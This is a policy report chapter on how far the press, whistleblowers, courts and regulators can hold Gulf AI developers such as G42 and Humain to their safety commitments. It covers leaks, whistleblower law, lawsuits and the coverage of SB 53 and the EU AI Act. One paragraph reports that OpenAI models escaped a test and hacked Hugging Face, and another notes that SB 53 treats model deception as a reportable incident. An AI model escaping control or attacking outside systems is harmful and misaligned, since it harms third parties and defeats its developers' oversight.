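Foreign newspapers are much freer to investigate the owners of Gulf developers. On 31 January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, had backed a $500 million purchase of 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial. Donald Trump's family launched this cryptocurrency company in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, later the US envoy to the Middle East. The buyer, a company called Aryam Investment 1, agreed to the purchase on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, and the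 deal stayed secret until the Journal's report more than a year later.

The Journal relied on company documents and people familiar with the matter. According to the documents, the buyers were to pay half the price up front, with $187 million going to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities linked to the Witkoffs. World Liberty's founders had registered nothing that identified the buyer. Two companies named Aryam Investment 1 had appeared within days of each other, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi, and no public record showed who owned them.

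Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and Martin Edelman, its general counsel, signed for the buyer. Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*, also describes the signatories as holding top positions at G42, and World Liberty confirmed the transaction to Weiss. The two men joined World Liberty's five-member board, but the company left them off its website's team page. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* also names them as directors, but it takes this from the Journal, so it adds little confirmation.

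World Liberty's website showed the Trump family's share falling from 75 to 38 per cent during 2025, so somebody had probably bought in. In May 2025 Fortune asked Eric Trump, the president's son and a co-founder, whether G42 was an investor. He would say only, "we've got some pretty meaningful investors". Reporters were asking the right question eight months before the answer came out, but they needed a source with the documents to answer it.

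The story matters for AI because, after the investment, the US government agreed in outline in May 2025 to let the UAE have about 500,000 advanced chips a year, with roughly a fifth for G42. The previous administration had held back because it feared the technology would reach China. This sequence does not prove that the investment led to the agreement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026) reported that World Liberty called any such claim "100% false" and that the White House also denied a connection. A person familiar with Tahnoon's side told the Journal that the purchase used no G42 money and that nobody had discussed it with Trump.

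The political response was quick but has produced little. On 4 February Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, referred the matter to the federal prosecutor in Delaware (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). A week later fifteen House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate the chip approvals (House Oversight Democrats, 2026). Their letter slightly overstates the case by treating the outline agreement for 500,000 chips as an approved export, when G42 had approval for 35,000.

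Senate Banking Democrats (2026) then asked whether the government committee that vets foreign investments had examined the purchase. They wrote that the committee did not appear to have reviewed the deal or even known of it. In a June letter, five senior Democrats were still asking Republican committee chairs to hold hearings (Senate Banking Democrats, 2026). The Defiant pointed out that the chairs could decline.

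Business continued after the Journal's article. Three weeks later, G42 announced that it was taking part in a State Department programme to secure the supply of AI chips. In August the Journal reported that Tahnoon and his co-investors also held 49 per cent of the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank, which had preliminary approval from a federal regulator, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026).

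More consequences may follow. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *State of WLFI*, a newsletter hostile to the company, WLFireside (2026) expects them to use their new power to demand documents. On 26 November, International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that a Democratic lawmaker was again questioning the deal's timing. Ten months of disclosure had kept attention on the deal but had done no visible harm to Tahnoon or G42.

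The story did reach readers in the UAE, so the Gulf press does not ignore such stories entirely. *Tahnoon-linked entity quietly buys into Trump-linked US crypto venture*, published in the UAE edition of the business newsletter EnterpriseAM, named the sheikh, gave the sums that went to the Trump family and raised the question of whether the stake would affect future chip exports. But the newsletter ran it as a deals item, credited the discovery to American papers, and mentioned neither G42 nor the executives who signed.

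### Two earlier investigations

The reporting on ToTok, a free messaging app, had a more immediate effect. The app spread quickly in the UAE, where the authorities blocked calls on rivals such as WhatsApp. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was using it to track users' conversations, movements and contacts. The paper relied on American officials who knew of a classified intelligence assessment, and on its own investigation of the app and its developers. ToTok denied spying. The Associated Press soon found that corporate records listed G42 as ToTok's only registered shareholder. The Senate Democrats' report links Peng Xiao to an app that American intelligence had identified as a spy tool.

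Apple and Google removed ToTok from their app stores, although Google briefly restored it. This sanction came from two American companies that ToTok needed to reach new users. No Emirati newspaper or regulator played a part in it. Anyone could also download the app and examine how it worked, so outsiders didn't have to rely on the company's denials.

In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal obtained an internal audit of Neom, the Saudi project to build new cities in the desert. The auditors found evidence that some managers had deliberately manipulated financial projections. They also estimated that completing the project would cost $8.8 trillion, more than 25 times the annual Saudi budget. Neom said the newspaper had misinterpreted the figures. Neom's chief executive had left the previous November, so the article did not cause his departure.

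Although Neom does not develop AI, it has the same owner and chairman as Humain, so the leaked audit is the best evidence that a reporter could one day obtain a safety record from Humain. Like an audit, a good record of a dangerous-capability test is a confidential document about whether managers told the truth. But Neom employed thousands of people and many foreign consultants, any of whom might have leaked a document. A team that tests AI models may have only a handful of members, so its managers would have far fewer suspects after a leak.

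### Money and ownership, but not model tests

In each investigation of G42 and its chairman, somebody in the United States held the evidence. World Liberty is an American company with American documents. American officials knew the intelligence on ToTok and were also the sources for the reports of G42's links with China that the Senate Democrats cite. Foreign reporters can investigate a Gulf developer's affairs when those affairs involve American money, technology or security.

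None of these investigations reported a test result, a decision about a capability threshold or an internal dispute over safety at G42, TII, MBZUAI or Humain. Smaller stories may have done so, but no well-known one is comparable to the Washington Post's account of GPT-4o. Likely reasons include fear of prosecution, weak protection for employees who talk, and a lack of interest. Newspapers pursue OpenAI's test results because its models are among the strongest in the world and hundreds of millions of people use them. Jais and Falcon are weaker and less widely used, and a middling developer in Europe probably also attracts few leaks about its tests. If a Gulf developer trained a frontier model, journalists would quickly become more interested, but the criminal law might stay the same.

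A reporter looking for G42's test records would do best to start with its American partners, Microsoft and Cerebras, whose staff may know something about how G42 tests its models. Even without a source, any journalist can ask G42 who carried out the external review due in February 2026 and report its answer or its refusal to give one.

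## What happens when an employee speaks out or leaves?

A reporter looking for an AI company's test record usually needs an employee who has seen it. Employees run the tests for dangerous abilities, see the scores before managers decide what to publish, and hear the objections that managers overrule. Outsiders can learn something by testing a released model, but not that an evaluator asked for another month and didn't get it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, lists whistleblower protection among the key ways to make AI companies more transparent.

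An employee with a concern can report it inside the company, report it to an authority such as a prosecutor, or speak publicly, which most people do only when they leave. An internal report carries the least risk and may get the problem fixed, but the public doesn't learn about it. A report to an authority can start an investigation. Speaking publicly reaches the most people but usually has the weakest legal protection.

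### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. That secrecy helps explain why outsiders took so long to hear of it. Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

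Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from the agreements. It acted under pressure from the press and its own staff, without an order from any court or regulator.

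The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law gave them little protection because it covers reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared came from legal conduct. They asked companies to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to tolerate public disclosure if those channels failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

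### Legal protection in the United States and Europe

California and the European Union have since extended their protections to AI. Congress has considered doing the same.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | All employees for violations of the law; only "covered employees", who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, for dangers that break no law | Violations of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
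| EU whistleblower directive of 2019, extended to the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors and former staff, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, a public authority or, under certain conditions, the public |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 but not passed | Employees of AI companies | Violations of federal law, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager |

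SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, so an employee who reports that the company didn't do so is reporting a violation of state law. If an evaluator at OpenAI finds that managers skipped a test the framework requires, the evaluator can tell the attorney general, and the law bars OpenAI from retaliating.

The evaluator's position is weaker if the company ran every required test but set the threshold too high. That breaks no law, so SB 53 protects the evaluator only if they are a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime the model commits largely on its own, or a loss of control. LawAI's *Whistleblower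 Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, notes that New York's law covers significant harm to even one person. If the evaluator went to a newspaper instead, SB 53 would offer no explicit protection in either case.

The statute protects employees more strongly once a dispute reaches court. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee only has to show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share reports with directors every quarter, except with any director accused in the report.

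SB 53 still has several gaps. LawAI notes that it leaves out contractors, who often do red-teaming and safety evaluations. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large", so a damages claim is a stronger deterrent. It is unclear what the attorney general could do about a danger that breaks no law. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, with publicly known models above the law's computing threshold.

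The EU directive gives less protection than SB 53 to employees who report dangers that break no rule, but much more to those who go public. They stay protected if they first reported to an authority that failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office has also run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

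The federal bill would cover dangers well below California's threshold. An employee who won a retaliation case could get the job back with double back pay. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill had not moved by June 2026, thirteen months after the Senate referred it to a committee. That June its sponsor, Chuck Grassley, and another senator, Chris Coons, proposed nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In September POGO, an American watchdog group, reported that the Senate had failed to bring the defence bill to the floor and might negotiate with the House using only the committee's version. In that case, an amendment meant for the floor would be included only if the negotiators added it.

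### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a long public post. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system under control.

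Staff at a Gulf developer would probably find it very hard to speak so openly about their employer and keep their jobs. Still, Coxon and his colleagues mostly disclosed opinions. They did not publish a test result or accuse Anthropic of breaking a specific promise in its framework. Coxon's post was much more useful to legislators deciding whether to worry about AI than to anyone checking whether Anthropic had followed its own rules.

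The resignation soon became the main motive for a bipartisan AI safety bill under negotiation in the Senate, according to a Semafor report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Less than three weeks later, the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican negotiator, said the committee could not take up a bill before the November election, according to Everett and Gold's (2026) *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

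Some employees have lost their jobs after raising concerns. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. In June, a former xAI engineer sued the company, alleging that it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026).

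In October three more people fired by OpenAI said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, as Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the researchers warned that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

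Outsiders can't easily tell who is right in these disputes, and both sides could be partly right. The evidence for a safety concern is often a confidential document, so an employee may have to prove the concern by breaking a confidentiality rule that most companies enforce for ordinary commercial reasons. Since 2016 American law has protected people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't protect them if they give the same document to a reporter.

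Non-disparagement agreements are also still in use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert assessment of nine AI companies, rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". In the best-known case, Meta persuaded an arbitrator in March 2025 to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive who had signed such an agreement when she left in 2017, from promoting her critical memoir. The book still became a bestseller, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee a month later, but few former employees can publicize their criticism through a published book and a Senate hearing.

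### What an engineer in the Gulf would risk

The G42 engineer in the earlier example has a record showing that managers released a model after it had reached the biological threshold. In California, breaking a published framework can be illegal, so the engineer would have a violation to report. The engineer could write to the UAE's AI ministry, which G42 says in its October 2025 report is responsible for overseeing AI. But G42's framework is only a company policy in the UAE, and no law requires G42 to follow it or clearly protects an employee who reports a breach.

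The engineer's right to live in the country may also depend on the job. Employers sponsor the residence permits of most foreign workers in the UAE, where foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population. Many engineers in California face similar pressure because they hold H-1B work visas, which generally give them 60 days to find another sponsor if they lose their jobs. The UAE gives many skilled workers up to six months, and well-paid specialists can get a ten-year "golden visa" that doesn't depend on an employer. In Saudi Arabia, reforms in 2021 let many foreign workers change jobs or leave the country without their employer's consent.

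The larger difference is what can happen after a dismissal. Under the UAE's labour law, a worker dismissed for making a serious and valid complaint to the labour ministry can get up to three months' pay. If the engineer has shown the record to anyone outside the company, G42 could complain to the police. The penal code sets a minimum of one year in prison for revealing, without permission, a secret learned through work. The UAE's law on informing foreign organisations and the Saudi law on classified information allow much longer sentences. Prosecutors in both countries can also ban a suspect from travelling while they investigate, even if the suspect has a ten-year visa.

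It is unknown how often Gulf developers would go this far, because there is no well-known case of an employee of G42, TII, MBZUAI or Humain publicly raising an AI safety concern. Staff may have had few serious concerns about models so far behind the frontier, or they may have decided to keep quiet.

### Whistleblower rules in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

Both countries have recently added protections, mainly for people who report financial crime or help with criminal cases.

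Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), the emirate's financial free zone, has its own commercial laws and courts. In December 2022, ADGM issued guidance encouraging companies in the zone to define whistleblowing broadly, with "unethical conduct" as one example of what they might include. Its binding regulations, issued in 2024, protect people who report, in good faith, a reasonable suspicion that a company has broken the zone's rules or committed a financial crime such as fraud or money laundering. Retaliation is an offence, and many companies must have written procedures for handling reports.

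A failed biological test is neither a financial crime nor an obvious breach of the zone's rules. The engineer might have a case if G42 had misled investors about the test, since that could be fraud. But the regulations cover companies in the zone, so the engineer would first have to establish whether the right one of G42's many subsidiaries is registered there. Even if it is, the regulations don't protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

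Saudi Arabia's 2024 law on protecting whistleblowers, witnesses, experts and victims lets the authorities hide a person's identity, provide physical protection and help with a change of job, and it punishes retaliation. These substantial protections could help someone at Humain who reported a bribe. But they apply only to reports of crimes, and releasing a model without proper safety tests isn't clearly a crime. An employee with a complaint about Humain's chairman would also be in a strange position, because the chairman is the prime minister and the public prosecution runs the protection programme.

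California's whistleblower law doesn't protect engineers in Abu Dhabi, because it covers only employees whose contracts fall under the state's law. SB 53 adds protection only at companies that have used more than a set amount of computing power. MBZUAI is a partial exception because it opened a research lab in Silicon Valley in 2025. Staff there can use the state's general protection for people who report violations of law, but their colleagues in Abu Dhabi, who may be working on the same model, cannot.

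### G42 Voice

With so little protection outside the company, an engineer's safest option is probably G42's own hotline, G42 Voice. G42 presents it as a way for employees, partners and others to raise concerns about how the company develops and uses AI. An outside company, Convercent, runs the hotline. People can report by phone or online and choose whether to give their name to everyone, only to Convercent, or to nobody. Investigators can ask people who report anonymously further questions through a password-protected message board.

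According to G42's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the hotline, Convercent passes the report to selected people inside G42 and to the company's outside lawyers. They investigate under G42's procedures, keep the person who filed it informed, and say at the end whether the findings are "substantiated or unsubstantiated". G42 forbids retaliation. It sends a report to the authorities only if it thinks they should have it or the law requires it.

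The page lists thirteen types of concern, including bribery, bullying, insider trading and conflicts of interest. AI safety isn't among them, so an evaluator would have to choose "Other" or "Code of Conduct Violation", or type in a new category. G42 could easily fix this, but the omission suggests that it took over a general compliance hotline and later described it as part of its AI safety system. G42's *Code of Conduct* (2022), one of the rulebooks behind the hotline, lists protecting the company's reputation as one purpose of its compliance programme. This is a common aim, but it can conflict with telling the public about a dangerous model.

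Such a hotline can still be valuable. If a middle manager has hidden a bad test result from G42's leaders, a report to it might reach someone who wants to know. The report also creates a dated record at an outside company, which an auditor could later compare with G42's account. MBZUAI's *Whistleblowing Policy* (2024) has sections on investigating concerns and on non-retaliation. Three of the Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had so little in place that the institute advised each of them to set up and publicise a whistleblower policy.

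But G42 Voice can't do much if the people at the top already know about the problem. Suppose the engineer reports that the chairman approved the release. The lawyers who receive the report work for G42, and the company decides whether anyone else should see it. Convercent can withhold the engineer's name, but it has no role in publishing the findings or overruling G42. The engineer may be identified anyway, because only a few people could have written a detailed report about one test. LawAI makes the same criticism of the internal channels that SB 53 requires. But an employee in California who gets no answer can take the complaint to the attorney general, which makes the internal report harder to ignore.

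### Foreign staff who can leave: Project Raven

The engineer might simply go home and speak from there. That has happened before in Abu Dhabi, in a case involving former American spies.

In January 2019 Reuters published the account of Lori Stroud, a former analyst at the US National Security Agency. She had moved to Abu Dhabi in 2014 to join Project Raven, a secret team of more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives who carried out surveillance for the UAE's government. Their targets included militants and foreign governments, but also journalists and human rights activists. An American contractor ran the project until 2016, when the UAE moved it to an Emirati company, DarkMatter. Some Americans chose to leave, but Stroud stayed.

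In 2017 she found that the team was also targeting Americans and complained to her managers. When she kept asking questions, they put her on leave, took her phones and passport, and had her escorted from the building. She could not leave the country for two months. After returning to the United States, she contacted FBI agents who had questioned her about the project on an earlier trip home.

Stroud tried all three routes. She lost her job for complaining internally and, for a while, was not allowed to leave. She could report to an authority and talk to Reuters only once she was in another country, and the public learned of the project almost two years after she had objected. In September 2021, three of the project's former American operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution for hacking and export offences. The settlement imposed no penalty on DarkMatter or the UAE.

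Some of the same people are now prominent in the UAE's AI industry. Faisal Al Bannai, who heads the government council that TII belongs to, founded DarkMatter. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, previously ran Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary. This doesn't show that either man was involved in how Stroud's managers treated her. Raven was also an intelligence operation, so an engineer who complains about a language model would probably get a milder response.

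A foreign passport doesn't guarantee that someone can leave the country. In May 2018 police at Dubai airport arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student who had been interviewing people about the UAE's security policy. A court sentenced him to life in prison for spying, which he denied. The president pardoned him days later, after he had spent six months in custody. Emirati engineers have a harder choice, since going abroad to speak out could mean leaving their families behind and not returning.

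Former foreign employees are still the most likely source of a safety disclosure about a Gulf developer. There are many of them, and a newspaper in London or New York could publish what they know. The FBI had a reason to act on Stroud's report because it involved spying on Americans, but a safety disclosure may not give the authorities a similar reason. If a former G42 engineer in London revealed a failed biological test, for example, the British police would have no obvious crime to investigate.

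## Can a court or regulator force the facts out?

Courts and some regulators can order a company to hand over records that no employee has leaked. Before trial in an American civil lawsuit, each side must give the other side the relevant documents it requests, a duty called discovery. The duty covers documents that damage a company's own case, and a judge can punish a company for hiding or destroying them. There is no well-known case of anyone using such a power to get safety records from G42, TII, MBZUAI or Humain.

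### What a lawsuit can reveal

Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before trial, in depositions, and lying in one is a crime. If the plaintiff wins, the court can award damages. A lawsuit can therefore detect a breach, disclose it and impose a sanction, but any of these steps can fail. Judges often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential, and most cases settle before trial. The plaintiff also needs an injury that the law recognises, so someone who merely doubts a company's safety claims can't demand its test records.

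Elon Musk's case against OpenAI revealed a lot even though he lost. Musk co-founded the company and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, alleging that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. In a deposition, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The court also unsealed Brockman's private notes from 2017. In one, he wrote that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the non-profit if they switched to a for-profit company three months later.

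The trial began in late April 2026. TweakTown's *Elon Musk loses OpenAI trial* found that it lacked the explosive revelations many people had expected, although the witnesses included Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. On 18 May, after deliberating for two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that the jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day.

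The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether the allegations were true. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He may struggle there because, according to Fortune (2026), the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

OpenAI paid Musk no damages, but the memo and the notes are still public. Most of this material concerns money, control and honesty, because discovery covers only what is relevant to the plaintiff's claims. A plaintiff who wanted OpenAI's biological test results would need a claim that depended on them.

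The lawsuits over deaths linked to Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, dealt more directly with product safety. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed. That November, with more lawsuits pending, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The families presumably got compensation, but the settlements meant that no jury would hear the evidence.

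Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The lawsuits may have contributed, but it had other problems too. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Futurism had reported that investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion.

California has since made such cases easier to bring. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a new law, SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue. But these families could sue because they had already suffered serious harm. Safety frameworks mostly deal with disasters that have not happened yet, so when a company skips a test, usually nobody has an injury to sue over.

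### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

A regulator can investigate before anyone is hurt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun that summer. According to CBS News, the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

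The FTC doesn't need a special AI law for this. A company that falsely tells customers it tests every model for dangerous abilities may be making an ordinary deceptive claim. However, the FTC generally keeps the documents it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so the public knows about the investigation but has learned little from it. The agency has also become less independent. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, which makes it easier to suspect political motives when it chooses whom to investigate.

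The FTC can pursue foreign companies if their conduct causes foreseeable injury in the United States or if important parts of that conduct take place there. If American customers had bought a G42 model because of the press release that overstated the scope of the company's framework, the FTC could at least ask questions. It would have a much weaker case if only people in Abu Dhabi had relied on the press release.

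### When a safety framework becomes law

California and the European Union have gone further and made safety frameworks a legal duty for the largest developers. GovBuddy's *SB 53* contains the text of California's law, SB 53. The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models.

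| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a duty to keep a framework | Developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and, with their affiliates, have revenue above $500 million | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Publication | The framework, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security | A summary, only where necessary to assess or reduce risk; the AI Office gets the full text within five business days |
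| Changes | For a material change, the new version and a justification within 30 days | A changelog for every update, explaining how and why the framework changed |
| Serious incidents | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
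| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The European Commission |

Californians can read the framework, while the EU gives its officials more detail and the public less. Signatories of the Code must also assess about once a year whether they have followed their frameworks, and record any failures and the reasons for them. This assessment would be very useful to outsiders, but the Code doesn't require signatories to publish it.

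Both systems address silent revisions, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification". If SB 53 applied to G42, the company would have 30 days to explain its apparent switch from the Frontier AI Governance Board to a differently named committee, unless it decided that the switch was immaterial. The Code would require it to record the change in a changelog even if only the name had changed.

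SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith. But the state has no routine way to check these statements. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI campaigns for stricter AI rules, but the law's text supports its point. Companies must say how they use outside evaluators, but they can choose how much to use them.

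In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A model's escape from control generally counts only if it causes death or injury, and harm to property counts only when it comes from a catastrophic risk, which starts at $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and the risk of catastrophe clearly rises. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

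California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has some capacity to enforce AI rules. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) describes the accountability programme he was setting up in February. By then his office had told xAI to stop its chatbot from producing sexual images of people without their consent. Bonta is an elected official with no stake in the companies he investigates.

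Other states are copying parts of the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) names New York and Illinois, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, so some of these laws may not last.

### Would these laws reach a Gulf developer?

SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a large enough model, whether or not they are American. A California court would still look for a connection with the state, such as customers there, because courts presume that state laws don't govern conduct that happens entirely elsewhere. TII could also argue that a foreign government's laboratory isn't a "person", which the law doesn't define.

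Humain would easily meet the revenue test. SB 53 adds the revenue of any affiliate that controls the developer or shares an owner with it, so Humain's total would include the revenue of the Public Investment Fund and all the companies the fund controls.

SB 53 doesn't cover Humain for now because the company's training falls below the law's computing threshold. As a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. For humain-m3's 428 billion parameters and roughly a trillion tokens of additional Arabic training, that comes to about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or one-fortieth of the threshold. The true figure is lower if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do. MiniMax used far more computing power to train the original model, but SB 53 seems to count only what a developer uses itself.

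The AI Act is clearer about foreign developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. This includes public authorities, whether or not they charge for the model. So TII is not exempt just because it belongs to a government or offers Falcon for free. MBZUAI might rely on an exemption for models made and used solely for scientific research, but that would be difficult for a model it had released to the public.

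Most Gulf models are too small for the strict duties. Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, less than half the EU threshold, and TII's models have mostly become smaller since. Open models below the threshold have only light duties, such as a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. But the roughly 11,000 chips that Humain may get for itself from its Nvidia expansion would take only about eleven days to train a model that passes the threshold.

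It is less clear who counts as the provider of Humain-m3. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed and releases it under its own name, which fits Humain's deal with MiniMax. However, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. Large models usually train on tens of trillions of tokens, so Humain's additional training was probably well below a third. Humain could therefore argue that most of the duties still belong to MiniMax. The question matters only if the model is available in Europe, which it will be if Humain releases the weights publicly as planned.

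No Gulf developer has signed the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

According to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026. A developer in Abu Dhabi might ignore such a demand, and a fine would be hard to collect there. The Commission could still keep the developer's products out of the EU, where Microsoft and other cloud companies have too much business to defy it. This would work well against a paid service but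 poorly against open weights, which people may already have downloaded.

### Who regulates AI in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh?

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a general AI law comparable to the EU's, and the officials who set AI policy also lead the developers. In January 2024 Abu Dhabi created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council to direct the emirate's AI policy, infrastructure and investment. The council began with a leader from each of the three Abu Dhabi developers, G42, TII and MBZUAI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also chairs G42, and the first members included G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and Faisal Al Bannai, who heads the government body that TII belongs to. The vice-chairman was Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who has chaired MBZUAI's board and sits on G42's.

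This council may not strictly be a regulator, since its public mandate is mainly to develop the industry. But if it wanted to know whether G42 had skipped a biological test, its chairman would have to question a company he also chairs. The UAE also has a federal minister of state for AI, whose office has issued guidelines and a charter of principles, but these are not binding in the way SB 53 is.

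In Saudi Arabia, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) sets national AI policy, publishes ethical principles and enforces the data protection law. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the boards of both SDAIA and Humain. SDAIA also developed ALLaM, which Humain later took over. SDAIA can fine companies for misusing personal data, but it is hard to imagine it publishing an adverse finding about its own chairman's company. This overlap can have advantages, because the chairman could order a dangerous model shut down within hours, but outsiders would probably never learn why he did.

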